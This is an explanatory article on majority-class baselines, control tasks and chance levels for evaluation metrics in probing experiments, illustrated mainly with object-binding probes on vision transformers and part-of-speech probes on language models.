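# Chance baselines and majority-class controls in probing experiments

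## What a probing experiment measures and why it needs a baseline

A probing experiment tests what information a neural network's internal activity carries. Researchers record the numbers a trained network computes between input and output, then train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict a chosen property of the input from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well, they call the property decodable from the network. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), perhaps the first such studies date from 2015 and tested whether vectors representing words carry grammatical and semantic information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

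The result of a probing experiment is usually an accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. A high accuracy can come from the network, the data or the probe, and you can't tell which from the accuracy alone. Separating these sources requires comparing the accuracy with another score, called a baseline, such as the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

### The procedure

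*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives the example of a network that has learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The experimenters want to know whether its internal vectors also encode the tense of a sentence's main verb.

Researchers first freeze the network, which means that its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed from then on. Otherwise the network could learn the property while the probe trained, and the result would describe the changed network instead of the original.

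Next, researchers run a set of inputs through the frozen network and save its activations at one layer. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next stage. The activations at that layer are the representation, and the probe receives only these, not the original sentence or image. Different layers can carry different information, so many studies repeat the experiment at every layer.

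Every input also needs a label, which is the correct value of the property, such as "past" or "present" for a sentence. Labels come from human annotators or hand-written rules, and the frozen network has no access to them.

The next step is to train the probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts a label from the sum. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Other probes add layers of computation between the representation and the prediction, which lets them fit more complicated patterns.

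The last step is to score the probe on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it. A probe can get its training examples right by memorizing the answers. Scoring it on held-out data reveals some of this memorization, but far from all of it.

In Belinkov's notation, f is the network, f_l(x) is its representation of an input x at layer l, and g is the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a prediction of the property z. The probe's score depends on f, g, the dataset used to train f on its original task, and the labelled examples used to train g. Changing any one of these four alone can change the score.

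According to the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probing experiment can test the hypothesis that a representation has features that predict a property, and that a given family of functions, such as linear ones, can pick up these features after a given kind of training on a given dataset. The hypothesis also requires that the features still work on held-out examples, and that they work better than those of a baseline representation.

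### Object binding and the IsSameObject question

Object binding means representing which parts or features belong to the same object. A person looking at a photograph of two zebras standing close together sees at once which head, torso and legs belong to which animal. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) uses this scene to point out that marking every striped region as "zebra" would not be enough to do this, because the label is equally true of both animals. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats binding in terms of features. A list of the features present in a scene does not specify how they combine. For example, "red, blue, square, circle" fits both a red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle.

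Much of the recent work on binding in artificial networks concerns vision transformers, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A vision transformer cuts an image into equal squares called patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. The network turns each patch's pixels into a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and passes all the results through a stack of layers (12, 24 or 32 in the original Base, Large and Huge sizes). Each patch keeps its own vector at every layer, and self-attention within each layer lets information pass between patches. The vector for a patch on a zebra's hoof thus starts with little more than the hoof's pixels and position, and by the middle of the network it may carry information about the leg, the animal or the grass.

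The IsSameObject question is whether the vector for one patch of a zebra carries information about which other patches lie on the same zebra. It comes from *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025). They reasoned that the patch is the smallest unit a vision transformer works with, so any grouping of features into objects has to show up as a relation between patches. IsSameObject is therefore a property of pairs, true if both patches lie on the same object and false otherwise. The probe receives both patches' vectors and returns a number between 0 and 1.

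Li and colleagues use images 518 pixels on a side and divide each into patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches and 936,396 different pairs. To keep the computation manageable, they draw 64 patches at random from each image in every round of training and use only the 2,016 pairs among those.

The labels come from object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, follows the same framework and assigns each patch to an object by majority vote among its pixels. Singal trains the probe on one set of images and evaluates it on another. Splitting by pairs instead would put the same vectors into both training and test sets, because two pairs from one image can share a patch.

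Singal's standard probe computes the score xᵀWy + b, where x and y are the two patch vectors, W is a square table of weights and b is a single number. It multiplies every number in x by every number in y, weights each product by the matching entry of W, and adds up the results and b. In a Large network, each vector has 1,024 numbers, so W has just over a million entries. W has to be symmetric because the order of the two patches should make no difference. That leaves about 525,000 free entries, which is a lot for a probe described as a small classifier.

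### Why a bare accuracy has no meaning

Belinkov puts the difficulty as a question. Suppose a probing experiment ends with a score of 87.8. Is that high or low?

Suppose an IsSameObject probe is 87.8% accurate. If half of the evaluated pairs lie on the same object and half on different objects, always answering "different" gives 50% accuracy, and the probe does far better. If 87.8% of the pairs lie on different objects, always answering "different" is as accurate as the probe. If 95% do, that answer is 95% accurate, and the probe does worse.

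The upper end of the accuracy scale, like the lower end, is not fixed. Labels contain errors, and an image patch on the border between two zebras contains part of each, so 100% may be out of reach for any method. Some of the studies in Belinkov's review compare a probe with a ceiling, such as human performance or the accuracy of a model built for the task.

### Four explanations of a high score

The arithmetic above depends on the label distribution. In a photograph with many objects, most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that has learned only this imbalance can still be right most of the time. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the majority-class baseline tests for this. The baseline is the accuracy obtained by always predicting the most common label in the evaluated data.

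A high score can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes the structure or only that the probe has learned the task. If a representation loses nothing of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn from it anything that is learnable from the input itself. The blog post compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects. To test for this explanation, researchers also train the probe on a control task, which pairs the same inputs with arbitrary labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Many studies add an untrained-network baseline, the score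 of the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights, to see how much the probe can extract before the network is trained.

A probe can also use secondary cues, which are information other than the property that also predicts the label. Two patches from the same object are usually close together, so, as Singal argues, a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Similar content is another cue, since patches that look alike often belong to one object. Secondary cues are harder to detect than memorisation because they are in the representation, they work on held-out images, and a control task does not reveal them, since its arbitrary labels are unrelated to distance. A cue-only baseline tests for a secondary cue by scoring a predictor that is given only that cue, here the distance between the two patches.

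The remaining explanation, which the experimenter hopes is right, is that the representation itself carries the property. The most direct check is a control set of altered inputs that keep their real labels but lack the structure under study. Accuracy should drop on this set if the explanation is correct. Even a clear drop is evidence only about what a probe can read from the network, not about whether the network uses that information. Barez and colleagues leave that question to separate, causal experiments.

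All of these explanations may contribute to a single score. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows why one control seldom suffices. Braun uses probes to look for signs that a language model saw a set of test questions during its training, by separating those questions from others it presumably never saw. Such a probe will use anything that separates the two sets, including topic and style. Braun therefore requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences in the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar pair of controls. One shuffles the labels of the training examples, and the other gives the classifier only short strings of characters from the text instead of the language model's activations.

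### Control tasks and control sets

The two controls have names that are easy to confuse, but they change opposite halves of the experiment. A control task changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. Hewitt and Liang assign one random label to each word in the vocabulary, so every occurrence of "dog" carries the same label in both the training and held-out data, whatever its role in the sentence. No network can have learned these random labels in advance, but a probe can learn them by recognising each word and storing its label, since the label stays the same. High accuracy on a control task is therefore evidence of the probe's ability to memorise labels.

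Plain shuffling is a different check. If the training labels are shuffled but the test labels are left correct, nothing the probe memorises can help it on the test data, so its score should fall to chance. If it does not, something in the procedure is probably leaking the answer.

A control set changes the inputs but keeps the labels. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) scramble images of simple shapes by rotating or rearranging their patches. This breaks up the continuous outline, but each pair of patches keeps its same-object or different-object label. They train the probe only on intact images and test it on the scrambled ones. If its accuracy stays high, something other than the outline, perhaps nearness or colour, is enough to predict the labels.

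When a probe scores high on a control task, researchers should use a simpler probe or less training data. High accuracy on a control set is a different problem: they should look for the cue that survived the alteration, which a simpler probe may well still use.

Ravichander and colleagues use a third, easily confused term, "control dataset", for data used to train the network itself. They select examples that all share one value of a property, such as only sentences in the past tense, so that tense cannot help the network with its task. They then probe the trained network for tense. This method addresses whether the network needed to learn a property that a probe can detect.

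## Computing the majority-class baseline

The majority-class baseline is the fraction of the evaluation data that has the most common label, so computing it requires only the labels, not a probe or a network. If the two patches lie on different objects in 726 out of 1,000 pairs, the baseline is 72.6%. Label counts are fixed in a dataset of labelled words or whole images, but with pairs of patches they also depend on how the experimenters draw the pairs, so the same set of photographs can give very different baselines.

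### Object sizes and the share of same-object pairs

Suppose an image consists of several regions, one per object, and region i fills a share p_i of the image. A patch drawn at random falls in region i with probability p_i. A second random patch also falls there with probability p_i, so both do with probability p_i². Adding this up over all regions gives the share of random pairs that lie on the same object:

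s = Σp_i²

The majority-class baseline for the image is the larger of s and 1 − s. With four equal regions, s = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so always answering "different" is right 75% of the time.

Because the formula squares the shares, large regions dominate it. Suppose one region fills half of an image and five others fill a tenth each. Then s = 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, and the baseline is 70% even though there are six regions. The largest region accounts for five out of every six same-object pairs, so a probe's accuracy on those pairs is mostly its accuracy on that region, which may well be a wall or the sky. With only two regions, s is at least one half whatever their sizes, so always answering "different" can never beat always answering "same".

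How experimenters treat the background can matter even more. Suppose two zebras each fill a tenth of a photograph and grass fills the rest. If the grass counts as an object, s = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and always answering "same" is 66% accurate. If the experimenters discard the grass patches, each zebra fills half of what remains and the baseline is 50%. If they keep the grass patches but label every pair of them "different" because grass is not an object, only 2% of pairs are "same", and always answering "different" is 98% accurate.

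The formula allows the second draw to return the same patch as the first. Excluding these repeats lowers s from 25% to 24.9% for four equal regions on a grid of 1,369 patches. Self-pairs have a larger effect if a program samples 64 patches and compares each one with all 64. The comparisons then include 64 pairs of a patch with itself, which are same-object pairs by definition, and this raises the share from 24.9% to 26.1%.

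For a whole dataset, s is the average of the per-image values, with each image weighted by the number of pairs it contributes. Counting the labels directly is simpler and safer, but the formula helps explain the count and catch errors in it.

### The decoding study by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues use ADE20K, a collection of photographs with a mask for each object, and find that answering "different" for every pair of patches is 72.6% accurate. The other 27.4% of pairs are therefore same-object pairs, about the share in an image with 3.65 equal regions. Drawing 64 patches at random from each image saves computation and, on average, leaves the baseline unchanged.

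Li and colleagues train several probes on the patch vectors to find out in what mathematical form the vectors encode IsSameObject. In the formulas below, x and y are again the two patch vectors, now with d numbers each, b is a trained constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

| Probe | Score for a pair | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(Wx + Wy + b) | W, one row of d numbers |
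| Diagonal quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b) | W, a table with d numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere |
| Quadratic | σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b) | W₁, a table of k rows and d columns, with k much smaller than d |
| Pointwise | Σ_c p(c)q(c), with p = softmax(W_c x + b) and q = softmax(W_c y + b) | W_c, one row per object class or identity |

The linear probe gives each patch a value and adds the two values, so it never compares the patches. Suppose every patch on zebra A has the value 3 and every patch on zebra B has the value 1. The values of two patches on A add up to 6, two on B to 2, and one on each to 4. Whatever the values are, the mixed pair's sum is halfway between the sums of the two same-zebra pairs, so no threshold can put both same-zebra pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other.

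The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each number in x by the number in the same place in y, so it does compare them. It has the same number of weights as the linear probe (1,024 in a Large network, plus the constant), so if it does better, extra weights can't be the reason.

The full quadratic probe also lets numbers in different places interact. W₂ is W₁ with the signs of some rows flipped, so agreement between the patches can count towards "same object" in some directions and against it in others. Li and colleagues found the sign flips hard to train, so they train a single symmetric table and then derive W₁ and W₂ from it.

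The pointwise probe classifies each patch separately. A softmax turns its scores for a patch into probabilities that add up to 1, so p(c) is the estimated probability that the first patch belongs to class c. The final score is the probability that two independent draws, one from each patch's distribution, would match. A probe that used only the regions' shares p_i would output Σp_i² for every pair, which is the overall share of same-object pairs. One version of the probe learns object identities. Another learns object classes, so even if it were perfect, it would treat the two zebras as one object.

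Li and colleagues ran these probes on every layer of DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without human labels. The full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward, peaking at 90.2% in layer 18. The diagonal version was more accurate than the linear probe but less accurate than the full quadratic one. They conclude from this that the information takes a quadratic form and is spread over many dimensions. They also argue that the network encodes more than shared category, because the class probes were less accurate too.

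They then trained quadratic probes on six more networks. Three are DINOv2 models of other sizes. The other three are CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches; and a supervised network, which learned to assign each image one ImageNet category. The table lists the networks from most to least accurate. Its second column gives the position of the best layer, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last.

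| Network | Best layer | Highest accuracy | Points above 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Supervised (Large) | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP (Large) | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE (Large) | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

These figures are from the conference proceedings. In another version of the paper, the last three scores are the same but belong to CLIP, MAE and the supervised network, in that order.

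The MAE probe is right on more than three pairs out of four, but always giving the same answer is right on almost as many. A single threshold on the distance between the two vectors, tested separately, reaches 77.2%. DINOv2-Large's 90.2% is a much stronger result, though only the 17.6 points above the constant answer need explaining.

### Why the networks need the same patches

Accuracies from different networks are comparable only if the probes use the same pairs. DINOv2 takes images 518 pixels on a side here, while CLIP normally takes 224. Some networks also use larger patches. The supervised one uses 16-pixel patches instead of 14-pixel ones, and a coarser grid can miss small objects.

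Cropping has a stronger effect. If each region in the image with four equal regions fills one quadrant of the frame, 75% of pairs in the full image are different-object pairs. Cropping to the top left quadrant leaves only same-object pairs, so the baseline rises to 100% and the majority answer becomes "same". A probe could therefore score 25 points higher on the cropped image than on the full one just by always giving the majority answer.

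Li and colleagues resize the inputs so that the patch grids of all the networks line up with DINOv2's. For CLIP, they enlarge the image until its shorter side is 518 pixels, cut it into several regions of 224 by 224 pixels, and divide each region into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch then covers the same part of the image as the corresponding DINOv2 patch, so the majority-class baseline is 72.6% for all seven networks.

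This equalises the labels but not the context. CLIP processes one region at a time, so a patch's vector can include information only from its own region, while a DINOv2 vector can include information from the whole image. Some of the gap between 82.9% and 90.2% may come from this difference in context rather than from how the two networks were trained.

### Natural and balanced pairs

Experimenters can keep pairs in the proportions that random drawing produces (natural sampling) or select equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs (balanced sampling). The choice changes both the baseline and the probe's accuracy, even if the probe's answer to each pair stays the same.

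A hypothetical probe is right on 80% of same-object pairs and 94% of different-object pairs. On natural pairs in ADE20K's proportions, its accuracy is 0.274 × 80% + 0.726 × 94% = 90.2%, against a baseline of 72.6%. On balanced pairs, its accuracy is the average of 80% and 94%, or 87%, against a baseline of 50%. Balancing the pairs lowers the accuracy by about three points but raises the margin over the baseline from 17.6 points to 37.

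Converting accuracy on natural pairs to accuracy on balanced pairs requires knowing the accuracy for each label. A probe that is right on every different-object pair and 64.2% of same-object pairs also scores 90.2% on natural pairs, but only 82.1% on balanced ones. A probe that is right on every same-object pair and 86.5% of different-object pairs scores 90.2% on natural pairs and 93.3% on balanced ones. Reporting accuracy separately for each label, as Singal does for some results, lets readers calculate the overall accuracy for any mix of labels.

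Comparing accuracies across studies is risky for the same reason. Tartaglini and Lepori report a majority-class baseline of 50.1% for their images of simple shapes, so their pairs are almost perfectly balanced. An accuracy of 72% would be about 22 points above the baseline in their data but slightly below the baseline in Li and colleagues' data.

Training pairs can also be balanced, which is a separate decision. Singal trains on balanced pairs from each image to keep the probe from learning to always answer "different". But a probe trained this way learns a 50% base rate for "same", so it will answer "same" too often on natural pairs. If the probe's outputs are accurate probabilities, Bayes' rule corrects for this by subtracting ln(0.726/0.274), or about 0.97, from the score before applying σ. The constant b can absorb this shift, so the weights do not need retraining.

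Even when the labels are balanced, a large object can supply most of the same-object pairs. If the experimenters choose uniformly among the same-object pairs in the image with one large region and five small ones, five out of six still come from the large region. To give each object equal weight, they would have to pick an object first and then two patches on it.

### Majority baselines within groups

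A single baseline for the whole dataset assumes that a predictor with no information about the property must give the same answer for every example. A network's activations usually carry enough other information to beat that baseline. For example, they may indicate what kind of image a patch comes from, and the most common label may differ between kinds.

A group-wise majority baseline predicts the most common label in each group of the data. If group g contains a share w_g of the data and its most common label has a share m_g within the group, the baseline accuracy is Σw_g m_g. It can't be lower than the pooled baseline, because each group's most common label is at least as frequent in that group as the label that is most common overall.

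Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the images are busy street scenes in which 10% of pairs are same-object pairs, and 20% are close-ups in which 90% are. If every image contributes the same number of pairs, the overall share of same-object pairs is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, so the pooled baseline is 74%. A predictor that uses only the image type can answer "different" for street scenes and "same" for close-ups. It is right 90% of the time, 16 points above the baseline, without distinguishing any objects within an image.

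These numbers are close to the 72.6% and 90.2% in Li and colleagues' study, so knowledge of the image type could explain part of their result, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. Li and colleagues show predictions that separate overlapping deer within a single photograph, which a constant answer for that photograph could not do. Also, each of the two vectors can carry the image type, so if the type is linearly readable, the linear probe could use it too, and the quadratic probe's advantage would have to come from something else. Determining how many of the 17.6 points come from image type would require a group-wise baseline computed on the same images.

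Sampling equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs from every image, as in Singal's training data, prevents the type of image from predicting the label. Balancing only the dataset as a whole does not guarantee this. If half the images contributed 90% same-object pairs and the other half 10%, the pooled baseline would be 50%, but the group-wise baseline would be 90%.

Groups can also exist within an image. In the photograph of two zebras on grass, with the grass counted as an object, the pooled baseline is 66%. A predictor that can only tell grass from zebra answers "same" when both patches are grass or both are zebra, and "different" otherwise. It is right on every pair that includes grass and on half of the pairs with both patches on zebras. Only the zebra pairs test whether a network can tell the two animals apart, and they make up just 4% of the sample, so this predictor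 is right on 98% of all pairs.

Smaller groups give higher group-wise baselines, and if each group contains only one pair, the baseline is 100% and uninformative. Researchers can avoid this by finding each group's most common label in the training data and scoring those predictions on the evaluation data. This requires groups that occur in both datasets, such as types of image instead of individual images.

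### The same baseline for words and sequences

For text, it is often most useful to compute the majority class separately for each word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, point out that a part-of-speech probe can learn to map the vector for "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. The matching baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

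Words that don't occur in the training data have no most common tag, so experimenters have to decide how to treat them. *Feature-Rich Part-of-speech Tagging for Morphologically Complex Languages* (2019), a study of Bulgarian, tries counting them all as errors, giving them the most common tag among nouns, verbs and other open classes, and guessing from the last letters of the word. Each method gives a somewhat different baseline, so a study should state which one it used.

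*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) computes this baseline for two sets of labels on English news text. One has 45 part-of-speech tags, and the other has 1,327 "supertags", which also describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. The paper repeats the calculation with smaller training sets for the probe.

| Share of the probe's training data | Part-of-speech baseline | Supertag baseline |
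|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 71.6% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 62.3% |

Even with 45 possible part-of-speech tags, a predictor without context is right on nine words out of ten, because most words nearly always have the same tag. The best probe on a trained language model reached 97.0% for parts of speech and 93.1% for supertags. Although lower, the supertag result is much stronger evidence that the network uses context, because it beats the baseline by 21.5 points, compared with 7.1 for parts of speech.

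The same comparison shows when a result is weak. In one network that Zhang and Bowman trained to reproduce its input sentence, the probe on the second layer reached 70.2% accuracy for parts of speech. That is almost 20 points below the accuracy possible from the word alone, though far above random guessing among 45 tags.

The table also shows that this baseline depends on the amount of training data. With 1% of the data, many words are rare or missing, and the baseline for parts of speech drops by eight points. A probe trained on a small sample needs a baseline computed from that same sample.

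Zhang and Bowman's results include a check on the calculation. Before a network's first layer, each word has a fixed vector that carries no context. A probe on these vectors can do no better than learn each word's most common tag, so its accuracy should match the baseline. With all the training data, probes on untrained word vectors scored between 90.1% and 90.2% for parts of speech, close to the baseline of 89.9%.

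In sequences, the groups can be positions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trains small networks on three artificial tasks and probes them for the correct answer at every position. In Parity, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S₃, it is the arrangement of three items after the rearrangements so far, with six possibilities. In Dyck, it is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10.

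A predictor that knows the position but not the input can give the most common answer for that position. The gap between these position-conditional baselines and a uniform guess varies widely.

| Task | Possible answers | Uniform guess | Position-conditional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | .5000 | .5000 |
| Dyck | 11 | .0909 | .2423 |
| S₃ | 6 | .1667 | .1771 |

Knowing the position doesn't raise the baseline for parity, since odd and even are equally likely at every position. In S₃, only two of the six arrangements are possible after the first step, which raises the average a little. The baseline rises most for Dyck because each bracket changes the depth by exactly one. The depth must be odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, which rules out about half of the answers at any position. The sequence must also start with an opening bracket and end with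 all brackets closed, which limits the possible depths further. A probe with 24% accuracy on Dyck would therefore do much better than uniform guessing without showing any knowledge of the particular brackets in the sequence.

### Counting the right data

The baseline has to come from the same examples as the reported accuracy. This means counting the labels only after drawing the evaluation set and applying every filter. A filter that drops patches on the border between objects, or objects below a certain size, changes the shares p_i and therefore the baseline. A baseline computed on the training images or copied from another study may then not apply.

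Computing the majority-class baseline requires counting how often each label occurs, not just how many labels there are. Jiang probes networks for bracket depth in real Python code, with 16 possible depths. A uniform guess would be right about 6% of the time, but only seven of the depths occur in Jiang's 2,000 pieces of code, and shallow ones dominate. A probe on the input layer of one network reaches 85.9% accuracy, which Jiang attributes to this imbalance. Weighting every depth equally, instead of every example, can change the accuracy by as much as 55 points.

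Each subgroup with its own reported accuracy needs its own majority-class baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores 85% on pairs of nearby patches and 92% on pairs of distant ones. If 80% of the nearby pairs are same-object pairs and 90% of the distant pairs are different-object pairs, the probe beats the baseline by five points on nearby pairs and two points on distant pairs. Its higher accuracy on distant pairs therefore doesn't show that it handles long distances better.

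Some subgroups contain only one label. Singal measures accuracy on same-object pairs alone and finds that it falls from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. Always answering "same" would be 100% accurate in every group, so the majority-class baseline does not help show whether these accuracies are good. The decline is still informative because a constant answer would be equally accurate at every size. Judging the accuracies themselves also requires knowing how often the probe answers "same" when the two patches lie on different objects.

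## Choosing a metric and testing a score against its chance level

The majority-class baseline is the chance level for accuracy. Other metrics have their own chance levels, some of which don't depend on the share of same-object pairs. A score above its chance level can still be due to luck, especially if the test set is small or its examples all come from a few images.

### Six metrics and their chance levels

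The table below compares six common metrics on the hypothetical probe from the previous section, which is right on 80% of same-object pairs and 94% of different-object pairs. In the formulas, r₁ and r₀ are these two rates, and π is the share of same-object pairs (27.4% for natural pairs and 50% for balanced ones). "Same" is the positive label.

| Metric | Formula | Chance level, natural pairs | Probe, natural pairs | Probe, balanced pairs |
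|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀ | 72.6% | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (r₁ + r₀)/2 | 50% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| AUC | Probability that a random same-object pair scores above a random different-object pair | 0.5 | – | – |
| F1 | 2PR/(P + R) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − e)/(1 − e) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy | Average of −log₂ q | 0.85 bits | – | – |

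AUC and cross-entropy have no entries for the probe because they depend on its scores for individual pairs, not just on its final answers.

Balanced accuracy gives both labels equal weight. A predictor that ignores the patches and answers "same" 30% of the time is right on 30% of same-object pairs and 70% of different-object pairs, which averages 50%. With K labels, the chance level is 1/K. The metric's weakness is that it depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "same". In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) used 355 construction scenes to test models that answer questions about images. Each scene had two versions, one with a worker near an excavator and one with the same worker far from it. One model answered "hazard" for all 710 images, so its balanced accuracy was exactly 50%. Its underlying score still tended to be higher when the worker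 was near, with an AUC of 0.633.

AUC needs no threshold, and its chance level is 0.5 for any mix of labels if ties count as half. However, pooling pairs from different images can raise the AUC of a score that contains no information about objects. In the invented dataset of street scenes and close-ups from the previous section, close-ups contain 69% of all same-object pairs but only 3% of all different-object pairs. A score of 1 for every pair in a close-up and 0 for every pair in a street scene has a pooled AUC of 0.83, but its AUC within any one image is 0.5. *Objects as Addresses* avoids this problem by computing AUC separately for each image and averaging the results with equal weight.

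F1 combines precision P, the share of "same" answers that are right, with recall R, which equals r₁. Always answering "same" on natural pairs gives a precision of 0.274 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.274/1.274 = 0.43. A coin toss gives 0.35. F1 doesn't count correct "different" answers, so it changes if "different" becomes the positive label. Always answering "different" then gives an F1 of 0.84, higher than the hypothetical probe's 0.82 in the table. Judging an F1 score therefore requires knowing which label is positive and how common it is.

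Cohen's kappa compares a probe's accuracy with e, the accuracy expected if the probe gave the same number of "same" answers but distributed them at random. The hypothetical probe on natural pairs has an accuracy of 90.2% and an e of 60.7%, so its kappa is (90.2 − 60.7)/(100 − 60.7) = 0.75. Any constant answer has a kappa of 0. The drawback is that e depends on the probe's own answers, so probes with equal accuracy can have different kappas. The previous section described two other probes with 90.2% accuracy. The one that is right on every different-object pair has a kappa of 0.72, and the one that is right on every same-object pair has a kappa of 0.78.

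Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. A probe with no information about individual pairs does best by giving "same" a probability of 27.4% every time, which scores the label entropy, −0.274 log₂ 0.274 − 0.726 log₂ 0.726 = 0.85 bits. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.1% loses about 10 bits on that pair, as much as the constant prediction loses on 12 pairs on average. A probe that was trained on balanced pairs and learned nothing will give each label 50% and score 1 bit, which is worse than the chance level of 0.85 bits on natural pairs.

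### Error reduction

Error reduction puts accuracies with different baselines on a common scale:

error reduction = (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

The share of the baseline's errors that a probe removes is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect score. In the study by Li and colleagues, always answering "different" is wrong on 27.4% of pairs, and the DINOv2-Large probe is wrong on 9.8%. The probe removes 17.6/27.4, or 64%, of the baseline's errors. The MAE probe removes 3.7/27.4, or 13.5%.

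Expressing margins as error reductions can change how a comparison looks. In Zhang and Bowman's study, the baselines left 10.1 points of error for parts of speech and 28.4 for supertags, so the margins of 7.1 and 21.5 points become error reductions of 70% and 76%. The supertag result is still stronger, but the difference is much smaller than it looks in points.

The formula assumes that 100% accuracy is possible. If the baseline is 98% and one label in a hundred is wrong, a method that always gives the true answer scores 99%, which is an error reduction of only 50%. Small labelling errors therefore matter most when the baseline is high.

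An earlier probing paper, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), used a related measure. The researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language models' vectors for their names. Numerical targets like these have no majority class, so the researchers shuffled the targets, trained the same kind of probe on them and averaged its error over 10 runs. They defined probe error reduction as 1 minus the ratio of the real probe's error to this average. For city coordinates it ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, although the predictions were typically off by thousands of kilometres.

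A probe trained on shuffled targets can fit noise and do worse than a constant prediction, which makes the real probe look better by comparison. In a comparison of linear probes for country populations, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of six models, at 0.372. Liétard and colleagues point out that GPT-2 also had the largest error of the six, and its high score came from an unusually large control error. A constant baseline, such as the average of the training targets, would not have this problem.

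### When accuracy and cross-entropy disagree

A probe can score better than chance on accuracy but worse than chance on cross-entropy. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer letter from the model's activations on 191 questions. They scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, or folds, and tests on each part after training on the other four.

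For one version of the model, the probe was 66.0% accurate. Zhang and colleagues give the chance level as 25% because there are four letters. But the letters are the correct answer 71, 70, 27 and 23 times, so always choosing the most common one is right 37.2% of the time. The probe beats that too, with an error reduction of 46%. Its cross-entropy, however, is 1.307 nats, slightly worse than the label entropy of 1.267 nats. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

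Uncertainty alone can't explain this, though Zhang and colleagues attribute it to accurate but uncertain predictions. A probe with 66% accuracy whose probabilities matched how often it was right would have a cross-entropy of at most about 1.01 nats, even if it spread the remaining probability evenly over the other three letters. The excess has to come from probabilities that don't match the outcomes, most likely from high confidence in wrong answers. That would not be surprising for a probe trained on about 150 examples of 2,048 numbers each.

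Cross-entropy can also rank probes differently than accuracy does. Of two other versions, the one with 64.9% accuracy had a better cross-entropy (1.122 nats) than the one with 69.1% accuracy (1.151 nats). Accuracy well above the majority-class baseline is enough to show that the activations carry some information about the answer, even if the cross-entropy is poor. Rescaling the probe's scores on separate data may correct the probabilities without changing any answers.

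Using 25% as the chance level matters more at another position in the same model, the internal vector that the model feeds back to itself before answering. The five probes there were between 32.5% and 41.9% accurate, all above 25%. But four of them were below 37.2%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common letter.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues use entropy as the baseline for measuring how much a network's representation reveals about binding. They generate images of 18 objects chosen from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. An image's object code O lists which of the 64 objects are present. Its feature code F lists only which of the eight colours and eight shapes are present.

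H(O) is the entropy of the object code, or the average number of bits needed to specify which objects an image contains. H(O | Z) is the number still needed by someone who knows the representation Z. Huang and colleagues define binding information as the difference:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

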